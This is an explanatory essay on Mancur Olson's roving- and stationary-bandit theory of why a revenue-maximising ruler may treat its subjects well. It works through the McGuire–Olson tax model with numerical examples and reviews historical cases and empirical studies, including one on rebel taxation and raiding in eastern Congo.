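# When a revenue-maximising ruler's interests match those of its subjects

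## What it means for a ruler's interests to match its subjects'

A ruler who wants only revenue can still have good reason to treat its subjects well. People produce more when they are safe and expect to keep part of what they earn, so the ruler collects more tax. This is a case of instrumental alignment, in which the ruler's conduct matches its subjects' welfare only because that conduct serves the ruler's own ends. The match can therefore end when the ruler's circumstances change, even if its character does not.

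The best-known modern version of the argument comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with a remark that the political scientist Edward Banfield recorded in a poor village in southern Italy. A villager told Banfield that monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and so fixes what goes wrong in it, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. When Olson read this as a student, it jarred with his democratic convictions. He could not deny that the owner of a country would want his property to be productive, but he did not believe that people live best as somebody's property. It took him many years to work out how much of the villager's argument he had to accept.

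### Feng Yu-hsiang and White Wolf

Olson found the answer by chance while reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China. Each had conquered a territory with an armed band, and each taxed the population heavily and kept much of the revenue. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was noted for using his army against bandits, and he had defeated the large force of a bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson, because Feng also took by force and, unlike the bandits, did not leave.

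His explanation depends on what the victims expect to happen next. A roving bandit plunders a place and moves on. Because next year's harvest will go to someone else, he has no reason to leave his victims seed, tools or any motive to plant. The victims know this and produce little, so there is soon little left for any bandit to steal. *Pai Lang*, a collection of accounts of White Wolf hosted by St Edward's University, describes raids of this kind, in which his men surprised a town's garrison, looted the town and left as suddenly as they had come.

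A stationary bandit holds a territory and regularly taxes the people in it. Because he expects to tax future harvests too, he wants his subjects to keep producing. He takes only part of their output, because people who keep nothing stop working. He drives off rival thieves, because he cannot tax what they steal, and he forbids killing and maiming, because his subjects are the source of his revenue. Once people can count on keeping what remains after tax, they save and invest, which raises his later revenue. He also provides other services when they would increase taxable income enough to be worth the expense. A bandit leader who reasons this way will settle down. Olson thinks governments larger than a tribe normally began like this, and that claims of divine right and popular consent were added later.

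The anecdote simplifies the history, because nobody was choosing between the two men as rival rulers. Feng fought White Wolf, whose name was Bai Lang, in the summer of 1914 as a brigade commander in the army of the new Chinese Republic, before the decade in which Olson places the warlords. White Wolf died that August. Not everyone feared him, and villagers' opinions of him depended a good deal on whom he robbed. According to The China Project's 2022 article *White Wolf*, which draws on the scholar Elizabeth Perry's work, villagers sang of him as a man who robbed the rich and helped the poor. His men killed more than 500 people in one attack in Anhui province, but most of the dead were officials, merchants, landlords and money-lenders, and he had ordered his men to spare labourers and artisans. Elsewhere opinion turned against him, above all in Gansu, where his troops massacred Muslims and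 local people joined the hunt for him.

At his peak, White Wolf commanded more than 20,000 men across five provinces. In his last months, as his fortunes declined, his advisers proposed that he declare himself emperor of a new dynasty. In Olson's terms, this would have turned him from a roving bandit into a stationary one, and he refused. The China Project does not give his reasons, but by then the government was hunting him and his army was close to splitting. A bandit gains from settling down only if he is strong enough to stay. Olson allows for such a case in a footnote, where he says that complete uncertainty about what territory an autocrat will control implies roving banditry.

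Feng and White Wolf illustrate the argument but do little to prove it. Its main support is the reasoning about incentives, along with Olson's broader observation that most people from the empire of Akkad to the French Revolution lived under autocrats, and civilisation still advanced. But he adds that many of the most remarkable advances took place in societies without autocrats, including ancient Athens, the north Italian city-states and the seventeenth-century Netherlands.

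### Why large populations do not simply agree to keep the peace

Olson thinks that small groups arrange peace among themselves without a bandit, but that large groups cannot, even though peace is worth so much to everyone. Peace is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a territory at once, as courts and roads do. Anyone who helps to provide it bears the full burden of his contribution but receives only a share of the benefit.

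The larger the group, the less each member gains from helping to keep the peace. Suppose that keeping a lookout takes ten days' work a year and prevents thefts worth a thousand days' work. In a band of ten families, each family's share of the saving is a hundred days' work, so any one family would gain by keeping the lookout alone. Among a million people, each person's share is less than a minute's work, and no one will give up ten days for that. In a small group, each family also notices what the others do and can help only if they do. Olson points to hunting and gathering bands of 50 to 100 people, who normally keep order by consensus and often have no chief. He says that despite many theories of a social contract, no one has ever found a large society whose members obtained peace by agreeing to it.

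This claim applies to large numbers of separate individuals, but a handful of leaders can still strike a bargain. Olson's example is England after the revolution of 1688–89. No faction was strong enough to subdue the others, so their leaders agreed on a Parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights to protect them from one another. Anarchy can therefore end without a stationary bandit, though Olson thinks a stationary bandit is by far the more common way out.

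Subjects are weak against an established ruler for the same reason. Each person who joins a revolt bears all of his own risk but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so Olson does not expect the masses to overthrow an autocrat merely because they would be better off without him. If subjects cannot discipline the ruler, how well they fare depends largely on the ruler's own interests.

### The rancher and the wolf

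Olson calls the relevant motive an encompassing interest, which is a stake in a society's total income large enough that its holder gains from making the society richer. A pickpocket in a large city bears almost none of the loss when people grow afraid to carry money, but a ruler that collects a third of all income bears a third of any fall in it and receives a third of any rise. The larger the ruler's share, the more it loses when it damages the country's economy.

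For this reason Olson rejects the phrase "predatory state", which other writers had used even for milder governments. A wolf preys on elk and does nothing to keep them alive. The stationary bandit is more like a rancher, who gives his cattle water and protection for his own gain. Olson insists that any image of the autocratic state must show the ruler both providing public goods and extracting the largest surplus it can.

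A ruler can have an encompassing interest only in a population that produces a surplus, just as a rancher keeps only animals that yield more than they cost. Olson notes that hunting and gathering peoples had little or no incentive to subjugate one another or to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile.

### Three different questions

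People who say that a ruler's interests match its subjects' may be answering any of three questions, and Olson's argument implies a different answer to each.

A stationary bandit gains when his subjects gain, as long as the gain shows up in income that he can tax. He has reason to build a road that carries grain to market, because the road will pay for itself in taxes. But taxes would not repay the cost of caring for people who are too old to work, so he would need a reason other than revenue to provide that care.

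Olson argues that the ruler does not stop taking where its subjects would want it to. Subjects would like taxes to cover the public goods they value and go no higher. The stationary bandit keeps raising taxes until a further increase would shrink production so much that he collected less. The villager's comparison misleads here because the owner of one house charges rent only for that house, and a tenant can look for another. An autocrat in effect owns all the wealth in the country, including the people's capacity to work, and can charge a monopolist's price for the use of any of it.

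Whether the subjects are better off depends on the alternative. Olson thinks their gain over anarchy is often colossal, but they may be much worse off than under the best government they could have. The table below gives invented figures for one farming household, assuming that guarding the district takes 10 sacks of grain per household each year.

| Who takes the grain | Sacks grown | Sacks taken | Sacks kept |
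|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandits | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A stationary bandit who taxes for revenue | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| A government that taxes only to pay the guards | 90 | 10 | 80 |

When the stationary bandit replaces the raiders, both sides gain. The household keeps 35 sacks instead of 10, and the bandit clears 25 sacks after paying for the guards, where the raiders had 10. But the household would keep 80 sacks under a government that taxed only for protection. A ruler who cares about revenue has no reason to move towards such a tax, because his surplus would fall from 25 sacks to nothing. The villager's point about repairs is sound, but it does not establish the villager's conclusion that monarchy is the best kind of government.

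Olson admits that pure self-interest is much too simple an account of human motives. He assumes it partly for fairness, since he treats democratic politicians as just as selfish as autocrats. The assumption also makes the test demanding, because any protection subjects have under a purely greedy ruler does not depend on the ruler's goodwill.

### Ibn Khaldun and Hobbes

The idea that a ruler profits from taxing subjects lightly dates back at least to *The Muqaddimah* (1377), in which the North African historian Ibn Khaldun observed that a dynasty collects more revenue from small assessments at its beginning than from large ones at its end. In his account, early rulers live simply and tax lightly, so their subjects see a profit in new enterprises, and the number of taxpayers and transactions grows. Later rulers acquire expensive habits and have to pay their soldiers more, so they raise rates,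 but so gradually that nobody can say who raised them. Eventually people see that little of their likely gain will be left after costs and taxes, and they give up the effort. Revenue falls, the ruler raises rates again to make up the loss, and business declines further, which he writes harms the dynasty itself.

Ibn Khaldun applied the same reasoning to rulers who go into trade for themselves. Such a ruler has far more money than any merchant and can force sellers to accept low prices and buyers to pay high ones. Merchants and farmers go out of business, and the ruler loses more in taxes than it earns from trading. He concluded that a ruler can improve its finances only by treating property owners fairly, so that they have reason to invest their capital.

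Olson credits Ibn Khaldun with sensing early that tax receipts fall once rates go high enough. Olson's rational autocrat stops raising rates when revenue is greatest, but the late dynasties in *The Muqaddimah* go past that point, under pressure from their own expenses and on the advice of merchants at court who want quick, untaxed profits. These rulers had an interest in moderation but did not act on it. Showing that a ruler would gain from treating its subjects well is therefore only part of showing that it will do so.

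In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) argues that the public does best where rulers' private interests are closest to the public interest, because rulers usually put their own interests first when the two conflict. He holds that the two are the same in a monarchy, because a king's riches, power and honour come only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects, and no king can be secure if his people are too poor or too divided to fight a war. A corrupt member of an assembly, by contrast, may gain more from treachery or civil war than from general prosperity.

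A few paragraphs later, Hobbes concedes that under a monarch any subject may lose everything he owns to enrich a favourite or flatterer, which he calls a great and inevitable inconvenience. He replies that assemblies do the same and have more favourites to satisfy, but this doesn't solve the problem under monarchs. A king's fortune depends on his subjects taken together, and ruining one family hardly changes the total. An encompassing interest therefore gives a ruler reason to protect the population as a source of income, but much less reason to protect any particular person in it. Hobbes's argument also depends heavily on his claim that a king's riches come only from those of his subjects. A king with another source of wealth could stay rich while his subjects were poor.

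Whether a ruler's interests match its subjects' therefore depends on how much it would take and what it would spend, how long it expects to go on collecting, and whether anyone can believe its promises. It also depends on whether the ruler's revenue relies on people's work, whether those people can leave or rival rulers compete for them, and what the ruler wants besides revenue.

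## How much would the ruler take, and what would it spend?

The grain figures above rest on an assumption about how much heavy taxes shrink a harvest. To work out what a revenue-maximising ruler would do, we need to know how people respond to taxes and how much public spending adds to what they produce. To study this, Olson and the economist Martin McGuire turned the argument about the settled bandit into a formal model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). They also proved that a majority whose members earn market incomes takes less for itself than an autocrat does.

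The ruler in this model is secure, expects to collect taxes indefinitely and wants the largest possible surplus after paying for public goods. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, sets out the full model, starting with potential income, which is what people would produce if taxes did not discourage them. Potential income rises with public spending, G, on services such as contract enforcement and protection against theft. A tax at rate t then discourages some of this production.

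Suppose that potential income is 40√G, where G is spending on public order. The square root means that each further unit of spending adds less income than the one before. If G is zero, people produce nothing. Suppose also that at tax rate t people produce only the fraction 1 − t of their potential, so a 30 per cent tax reduces output by 30 per cent. Real people may respond to taxes more or less strongly, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic simple. Azfar and McGuire use the same two formulas in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, but without the 40, which only sets the scale.

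### Setting the tax rate

The ruler collects a share t of what people actually produce, so its revenue is t × (1 − t) × 40√G. Public spending, G, changes the amount of revenue but not the tax rate that maximises it. That rate is one half, where t × (1 − t) is largest. The ruler can therefore choose its tax rate first and its spending afterwards.

With G at 25, for instance, potential income is 200. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, people produce 150 and pay 37.5. At 50 per cent they produce 100 and pay 50, the most the ruler can collect. At 75 per cent they produce only 50 and pay 37.5, so the ruler gains nothing by tripling the rate from 25 per cent. The late dynasties Ibn Khaldun described taxed above the rate that would have raised the most revenue.

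The last few points of tax add little to the ruler's revenue but cost its subjects a great deal. At 45 per cent the ruler would collect 49.5, only half a unit less than the maximum, while its subjects would keep 60.5 instead of 50. A ruler who cares only about revenue takes the extra half unit anyway. Olson believes the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and that the Roman Empire eventually raised its rates at least to the revenue-maximising level.

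The tax rate that raises the most revenue depends on how strongly people respond to taxation. If a tax at rate t left only a fraction 1 − 2t of potential income, revenue would be greatest at 25 per cent. Subjects who can move away or hide their income therefore face a lower rate, even from an equally greedy ruler.

### Deciding what to spend

Once the ruler has set its rate at one half, its revenue is 10√G. It will pay for more courts or guards only if each extra unit it spends brings back at least a unit in tax. If it spends 16, it collects 40 and keeps 24. If it spends 25, it collects 50 and keeps 25. If it spends 36, it collects 60 but keeps only 24. So it spends 25. People then produce 100, of which they keep 50, and the ruler has a surplus of 25.

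At this point one more unit of public spending would add about two units to income, and the ruler would receive half of that. Olson's general rule is that a ruler keeps spending until the last unit raises national income by the reciprocal of the ruler's share of any increase. A ruler who receives half stops when the last unit adds two, and one who receives a third stops when it adds three, because a third of three just repays the unit spent.

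The rule leaves out many projects that would make the country richer. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and would raise income by 15. The ruler would get back half of that, 7.5, in tax, so it does not build the bridge, though its subjects would gain 7.5 and the country would gain 5. It would build a bridge that raised income by 25, because that would bring in 12.5. An encompassing interest therefore gives a ruler reason to provide only the public goods with the highest returns.

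### The government its subjects would choose

For comparison, McGuire imagines a society whose members have already agreed on how to distribute income. They tax one another only to pay for public goods, so spending equals revenue. In the example, √G is therefore 40t(1 − t), and people keep 1,600t(1 − t)³ after tax. That amount is largest when t is one quarter. The government then spends 56.25, and people produce 225 and keep 168.75.

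Under the revenue-maximising ruler, subjects keep 50, which is 118.75 less. The ruler's surplus accounts for only 25 of the difference. People never produce the other 93.75.

Both governments stop spending on public works when the last unit adds two to income, so this does not happen because the ruler is too mean with public works. The ruler pays for the last unit out of money it has already collected, so the unit costs it one, but it receives only half the benefit. The consensual government counts the whole benefit, but it has to raise its tax rate to pay for another unit, and the higher rate discourages one unit of production, which brings the true cost to two.

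The harm in this example starts with the tax rate. At a rate of one half, people lose half their potential output instead of a quarter. Public spending also achieves less, because heavily taxed people make less use of a road or a court. The ruler therefore spends less than half as much as the consensual government, even though both stop spending at the same return. The returns match exactly because the example assumes a straight-line response to taxes. In McGuire's more general version, the cost of raising another unit of revenue rises with the tax rate, and the ruler stops spending at a higher return than its subjects would choose.

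A limit on taxes would help the subjects, but it would also weaken the ruler's motive to spend on public goods. Suppose a law held the tax rate to one quarter but let the ruler decide how much to spend. The ruler would receive only a quarter of any increase in income, so it would stop when the last unit of spending added four units of income, and it would spend about 14 instead of 25. Its subjects would keep about 84 instead of 50, but that is only about half of what they would have under a government that taxed at the same rate and spent all the revenue on public goods.

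The subjects also could not easily make up the shortfall themselves. Azfar and McGuire prove that a perfectly democratic local government, free to levy taxes and provide public goods in a territory where an autocrat already does both, would choose to do neither. In the worked example, each unit of extra local spending would cost people two units of after-tax income and return only one, because the ruler already takes half of what they earn. They allow an exception where the local government is much better than the ruler at producing some public good. Otherwise, an autocrat can safely permit local democracy and even earn credit for it abroad.

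The prediction that a selfish ruler spends too little is less certain than the prediction that it taxes too much. In the 1996 model, taxes affect people only by making work less rewarding. But taxes also make people poorer, and poorer people may work more to make up the loss. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, lets people choose how much to work and finds that an autocrat may then provide more public capital than a consensual government would. Heavy taxation can deplete the tax base so much that the ruler invests more to restore some of it.

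### Rulers who also earn income in the market

A pure autocrat lives entirely on taxes, but many governments answer to people who also farm, trade or work for wages, and who suffer directly when the economy shrinks. McGuire and Olson use F for the share of market income that the ruling group earns. F depends on the group's income, not its size, so a majority of poor voters might have an F of only a quarter, while a small class of landowners might have an F of a half.

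The group earns a share F of national income in the market and takes a share t of what everyone else earns in taxes, so its total share, S, is F + (1 − F)t. A pure autocrat earns nothing in the market, so its total share is the tax rate, t. The reciprocal rule applies to the whole of S because a group has more reason to pay for public goods when they raise its own earnings as well as its tax revenue.

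Suppose a group earning a quarter of market income takes over from the ruler in the example and considers cutting the tax rate from 50 to 45 per cent. Revenue would fall by 0.5, but people's after-tax earnings would rise by 10.5, and the group would receive a quarter of that rise. Its net gain would be about 2, so it makes the cut, and it keeps cutting until the rate reaches one third. It then spends about 44 on public goods and keeps about 15 for itself.

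| Who decides | Tax rate | Public spending | Income produced | People keep after tax | Surplus for the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ruler living on taxes alone | 1/2 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| A group earning 1/4 of market income | 1/3 | 44.4 | 177.8 | 118.5 | 14.8 |
| A group earning 1/3 or more | 1/4 | 56.25 | 225 | 168.75 | 0 |

The last row matches the government that subjects would choose for themselves. A group that earns a third of market income takes nothing from the others, although it has the power to do so and cares only about its own income. This is because, when the tax rate is already one quarter, collecting one more unit of tax discourages people from earning two units of income, so their after-tax income falls by three. The group bears a third of this loss, which cancels its gain. A group that earns half of all income would lose 1.5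 units for every extra unit it took.

McGuire and Olson call such a group a super-encompassing interest. Its stake in the economy is so large that it redistributes no income to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods. The threshold of one third is specific to this example and would be higher where taxes discouraged less work. The result does not require the rulers to be benevolent or even a majority. McGuire notes that a ruling elite with a broad enough ownership stake would treat the powerless as an idealised democracy would.

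This protection depends on the rulers' being unable to separate their own income from everyone else's, as in the model, where everyone pays the same tax rate and benefits from the same public goods. McGuire also works out what happens when a ruling population can tax another group at a different rate and provide its public goods separately. He calls this internal colonisation and has in mind countries where one ethnic group controls the state. Even if the ruling population governs itself by consensus, it taxes the other group at the revenue-maximising rate and spends on that group only what an autocrat would. The rulers could therefore be super-encompassing towards their own group while acting as stationary bandits towards the other. If the excluded group were a separate economy with the productive capacity in the example, it would pay half its income in tax, receive 25 in public spending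 and leave the rulers a surplus of 25.

### Whether democracies tax less in practice

If voters earn most of a country's income, the model implies that a democracy should have lower taxes than an autocracy. The economist Eli Dourado checked this in a short post, *An Olsonian puzzle*, and found the opposite. He compared government spending with scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in 162 countries. He estimated that, at an average level of wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 per cent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 per cent. The relationship remained positive and statistically significant when he used tax burdens instead of spending and when he controlled for income per person.

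Part of the answer may be that official budgets leave out much of what autocrats take. In the worked example, the ruler spends 25 per cent of national income on public goods and keeps another 25 per cent. If the ruler's share goes into private accounts, spending statistics will include only the public goods. The group that earns a quarter of market income spends a third of national income on public goods and payments to itself, so it would appear to spend more than the ruler. This is a weaker reply to Dourado's check with tax burdens, unless rulers also collect through bribes, forced labour or monopolies that tax statistics leave out.

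The comparison also assumes that taxes do equal damage under every kind of government. Azfar and McGuire make this assumption to be impartial, but real governments differ greatly in their ability to collect taxes. A country where employers report wages and most people pay can raise a lot of revenue. An autocrat whose subjects hide their crops and trade in cash may have a much lower revenue-maximising rate, so a low rate may reflect weakness rather than restraint. Dourado's comparison across countries cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

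Voters also want things that the model leaves out. Its public goods matter only because they raise production, but Azfar and McGuire acknowledge that people value many real public goods for their own sake. A democracy may tax heavily to pay for pensions or hospitals, and its citizens may be better off for it. This weakens the prediction about tax rates, but it does not imply that an autocrat would be more generous.

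Olson warned against concluding that democracies always redistribute less. His reasoning about majorities applies only when a broad interest governs, and lobbies and small parties often have narrow interests. He estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's income-earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, such a lobby has no reason to stop seeking favours until society loses at least a hundred times what the lobby's members gain. A democracy run by many such groups could tax and waste a great deal without contradicting the theory. But this defence makes the theory harder to test, since one would have to know which interests control each government before predicting its tax rate.

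A better test compares each country with itself as its government changes, so that lasting differences in geography or culture cannot produce the result. Kammas and Sarantides (2019), in *Do dictatorships redistribute more?*, did this with data on 146 countries from 1960 to 2010. They divided the years into short periods and related the type of government at the start of each period to redistribution at its end. They also allowed for income per person, openness to trade, and the share of children and old people in the population.

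They measured redistribution by how much taxes and cash transfers lowered the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all. On average, governments reduced inequality by 5.19 points. In the basic estimates, dictatorships reduced it by 1.3 to 2.54 points more than democracies did, depending on how the researchers classified governments.

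Kammas and Sarantides also found no relationship between the type of government and the level of taxation. They did find differences in spending: dictatorships relied more on cash transfers, while democracies spent more on health and education. Of the earlier studies they review, some found no clear link between democracy and taxes, and one found that democracy increased tax revenue.

The researchers built a version of the McGuire–Olson model in which a ruler with a larger stake in its citizens' income sets a lower tax rate and spends a larger share of its revenue on productive public services. Their evidence fits the prediction about services but does not support the one about taxes. In the worked example, the autocrat spends half its revenue on public goods, the group earning a quarter of market income spends three quarters, and the super-encompassing group spends all of it. The difference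 in health and education spending fits this pattern.

The finding that dictatorships reduced inequality more through taxes and transfers doesn't show how much the dictators kept. McGuire and Olson use "redistribution" to mean money that goes from producers to rulers. Kammas and Sarantides use the Gini coefficient, which falls when cash goes to poor households and rises when it goes to the ruler's rich relatives. They suggest that autocrats use cash to buy the support of small, influential groups, whereas the ruler in McGuire and Olson's model pays nothing to stay in power.

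The inequality database fills gaps with estimates, which critics consider least reliable for poor countries. Kammas and Sarantides found that their result held when they excluded the most uncertain tenth of observations, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Soviet Union and its satellites. Countries may also become democratic for reasons that directly affect redistribution, so the researchers used the spread of democracy among a country's neighbours to predict its type of government. The result held again, though they acknowledge that this is not the same as assigning governments at random.

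### Whether a ruler can be worse than anarchy

Any ruler looks better than none in the worked example only because it assumes that people produce nothing without public order. Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, find that a primitive state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends can leave both total output and popular welfare lower than anarchy or organised banditry would.

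A small change to the example produces such a case. Suppose that people could produce and keep 80 without any ruler, perhaps by farming scattered plots and guarding them with their neighbours, and that public spending adds 40√G to this. The ruler still taxes at one half and spends 25, because these are still the best choices for its revenue. Potential income is now 280. People produce 140 and keep 70, so they are worse off than before the ruler came, although the country produces far more. The ruler has a surplus of 45, so it has every reason to stay. In this version, the subjects lose whenever they could have kept more than about 67 by themselves. If they could have kept more than 200, total output would fall too.

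Moselle and Polak also argue that a ruler's ability to provide public goods can make its subjects worse off once taxes adjust. This cannot happen in the McGuire–Olson model, because the ruler's best tax rate does not depend on public spending, so people always keep the same fraction of a larger income. But some public works make people easier to tax. For example, a road that farmers use to take grain to market also makes it easier for the tax collector to reach their village. If the road raised income from 100 to 110 and allowed the ruler to raise its tax rate from 50 to 60 per cent, people would keep 44 instead of 50. The ruler would collect 66 instead of 50, so it would build the road if it cost less than 16. Moselle and Polak add that a predatory state may look like one founded on a contract because both protect people, but the predatory state chooses public goods for the revenue they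 bring.

These results describe what can happen, but not how often it does. The main reply is that people without a ruler may have much less than 80. Grossman's *Make us a king* models a society in which each person chooses whether to produce or prey on others. A king can enforce a collective decision to devote resources to protecting producers, but he runs the state to maximise the consumption of a ruling elite. Grossman finds that if predators are effective enough, everyone is better off with this king than without one, including people who would otherwise be predators. Olson's claim that the gains from order are colossal is therefore most convincing where raiders can easily take what farmers produce.

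People may be better off with no government where they can protect themselves reasonably well, or where the existing government is especially destructive. *Anarchy and Development* argues that the poorest countries often have no realistic chance of a limited government that protects property, and must choose between a predatory government and none. It concludes that many predatory governments do their citizens more harm than good. To tell whether subjects have gained from a ruler that guards roads and punishes thieves, an observer would also need to know what they could have produced and kept without it.

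## How long does the ruler expect to collect?

McGuire and Olson's ruler pays for courts and guards because it expects to collect taxes indefinitely. A ruler that may lose power next year can count much less on taxing next year's harvest, and may do better by taking what its subjects already own. Whether it would do better depends on how much it could seize, how much it could collect in tax and how likely it is to stay in power.

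### Taxing or seizing

Suppose a ruler can seize its subjects' property once, which yields S. People then have little left and little reason to produce, so it collects only a small amount, s, in each later period. If it taxes instead, it collects T in every period. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much next period's revenue is worth to it now. Revenue two periods away is worth δ², and so on. The whole stream of taxes is therefore worth T/(1 − δ), while seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing pays at least as well when

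δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose seizing brings in S = 100 now and s = 5 in every later period, while taxing brings in T = 40 every period. By taxing, the ruler gives up 60 now and gains 35 in every later period, so taxing is better if its discount factor is above 60/95, or about 0.63. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxes are worth 400 and seizing is worth 145, so the ruler taxes. At 0.5, taxes are worth 80 and seizing is worth 105, so it seizes.

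If a ruler discounts the future only because it might lose power, a 20 per cent chance of losing power each period gives it a discount factor of 0.8. Such a ruler seizes once the risk exceeds about 37 per cent a period, which puts its discount factor below about 0.63. An impatient ruler seizes at a lower risk, about 30 per cent if it values revenue it is sure to collect next period at nine tenths of today's.

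Subjects who recover quickly from plunder are in more danger, because the ruler loses less future revenue by plundering them. If s were 30 instead of 5, the ruler would seize at any risk above 14 per cent. Savings that the ruler can seize but cannot easily tax have a similar effect. Raising S to 200 while T and s stay the same lowers the limit to about 18 per cent. A better tax system protects people from seizure, since a ruler that could collect 50 a period would not seize until the risk passed 47 per cent.

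If a ruler knows exactly when it will leave, it waits until its last period to seize everything. With two periods left and no other reason to discount future revenue, it collects a total of 140 if it taxes now and seizes at the end, but 105 if it seizes now. Subjects who know the date will hide or consume their property before then.

### Taking one asset at a time

A ruler can tax some assets and confiscate others. Olson argues that an autocrat gains by confiscating an asset if the tax it would yield during his time in power is less than its total value. An orchard worth 100 that yields 4 a year in tax is therefore safe only from a ruler who expects to stay more than 25 years. The formula above gives the same answer. With S = 100, T = 4 and s = 0, the threshold is 0.96, which means a 4 per cent risk of losing power each year.

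A ruler might tax wages moderately for decades and still seize an orchard. The assets most at risk are durable, easy to seize and lightly taxed relative to their value. A market stall worth 20 that pays 10 a year in fees is safe from a ruler who expects to stay more than two years.

The danger is smaller than the rule implies if one seizure frightens other owners. If neighbours respond by planting fewer trees, and the ruler loses another 1 a year in tax, the orchard is safe from a ruler who expects to collect for more than 20 years. But fear also does harm before any seizure, because people who expect to lose an orchard may never plant it.

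A ruler with a short horizon can also default on its debts, print money to spend on itself or stop enforcing long-term contracts. Olson notes that history has almost countless examples of this. An autocrat with no reason to care about future output has the same incentives as a roving bandit, even if he stays in one place.

### Rebels who could no longer tax

In eastern Congo, researchers were able to observe what armed men do when they lose the prospect of regular taxes. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) studies the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group that from 2005 controlled most of Basile, a remote district of South Kivu province. The group levied a poll tax in 94 per cent of its villages and tolls in 83 per cent. Households paid it about $65 a year on average. It also ran courts, and armed groups attacked its villages about half as often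 as villages elsewhere. In one area, local chiefs had asked the FDLR's leaders for protection, and the group sent five or six fighters to each village.

In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Kimia II, an operation with about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The FDLR left Basile's villages without a fight and settled in the surrounding forest. By 2011 it had lost 90 per cent of the villages it had held there. But the army did not occupy about a fifth of them, and its soldiers often lived in distant barracks. The rebels could no longer collect taxes, but they could still rob people at night.

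The research team interviewed members of 1,537 randomly selected households in 239 villages, consulted local experts and reconstructed each village's history back to 1995. The team compared villages the FDLR had controlled in 2008 with other villages, before and after the operation. The main comparison covers 193 villages, because the team excluded a district where a later army policy had let in other FDLR units. The government had launched Kimia II as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so it was probably not reacting to growing violence in Basile. FDLR attacks had also not been rising faster there before 2009.

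The table below gives the estimated effects. For violence, the figures are the chance that a village experiences it in a given year.

| Outcome in villages the FDLR had controlled | Before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Any FDLR attack | 7% | up 24 percentage points |
| FDLR attack to pillage | 4% | up 22 points |
| Kidnapping | 6% | up 23 points |
| Plunder | 7% | up 20 points |
| Rape | 4% | up 12 points |
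| Death | 6% | no clear change |
| Tax paid per household each year | $67 | down $27 |
| Tax and stolen goods per household each year | $68 | down $24 |

Households paid less to armed men after the operation, even counting what raiders stole. State officers now collected informal taxes at a lower rate, but the army could not keep the rebels out. Henn and colleagues conclude that the operation made villagers better off only if they would have accepted much greater exposure to rape, plunder and kidnapping in exchange for about $24 a year. The raids continued for four or five years. Former fighters said the raids stopped when the army gained firm control of the area and they could no longer even pillage. They then moved to other provinces, they said.

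The rebels' earlier restraint had made financial sense. A raid brought in goods worth about $5,465 on average, while taxing a village brought in about $1,490 a month, so a group that expected to go on taxing for more than 3.7 months did better by not raiding. Under the tax-or-seize condition, with monthly periods and no revenue after a raid, taxing was more profitable if the risk of losing the village was below 27 per cent a month. A raid actually left something to tax, so the rebels would have had to expect to go on taxing for somewhat longer than 3.7 months for restraint to be more profitable.

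Attempts at conquest did not increase after the rebels lost territory, and punishment attacks rose by only about 4 points, so neither reconquest nor revenge seems to explain most of the raids. The raiders targeted richer households, which they identified through informants in the villages, rather than officials, members of armed groups or relatives of chiefs. In interviews, 22 of the fighters described 51 attacks, and pillage was the motive for 42 of them.

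Attacks rose only in villages where the rebels now rarely collected taxes, which supports the explanation based on lost future revenue. The rebels had also become poorer, but if poverty alone had driven them to steal, they should have attacked villages of every kind. Kimia II ended the rebels' current taxes along with their future ones, however, so it does not isolate what happens when a ruler only begins to doubt that it will last.

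Negotiation had different results. Under the Sun City agreement, which ended the Second Congo War, the government took several rebel groups into the army. Among the villages those groups had controlled, the share under rebel control fell from 90 per cent to less than 10 per cent within three years, and the share that experienced violence fell from 30 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Unlike the FDLR in the forest, rebels who joined the state had an alternative to plunder.

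The agreement's drawbacks appeared later, as new armed groups multiplied and some demanded posts in the army or government, apparently because other groups had been rewarded for rebelling. Former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army, and mutinies became more common. The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence on the raids, since it rests largely on timing and interviews, and the agreement involved different groups in an earlier period. Still, it suggests that a government that buys out one set of bandits may attract more unless it can credibly refuse to buy out the next.

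### Who comes next

An autocrat who has defeated every rival will still die, and autocracies have no reliable way to replace him. Olson traces this to absolute power, because a court or council strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove or restrain the present one. An absolute ruler cannot allow such a body to exist. So even when the current ruler is secure, people making long-term investments have to consider who might follow him.

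Dynasties reduce this problem. A king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job, but if everyone expects him to inherit, rivals have less reason to fight over the throne. A king who cares about his heir also has reason to care about taxes collected after his own death. Suppose that in each period he has a 25 per cent chance of dying and a 15 per cent chance of losing the throne to a rebel. If he cares only about his own revenue, his discount factor is 0.6, and in the first example he would seize. If he values his heir's revenue as much as his own, only the risk from rebels matters, so his discount factor is 0.85 and he taxes. In Olson's view, subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

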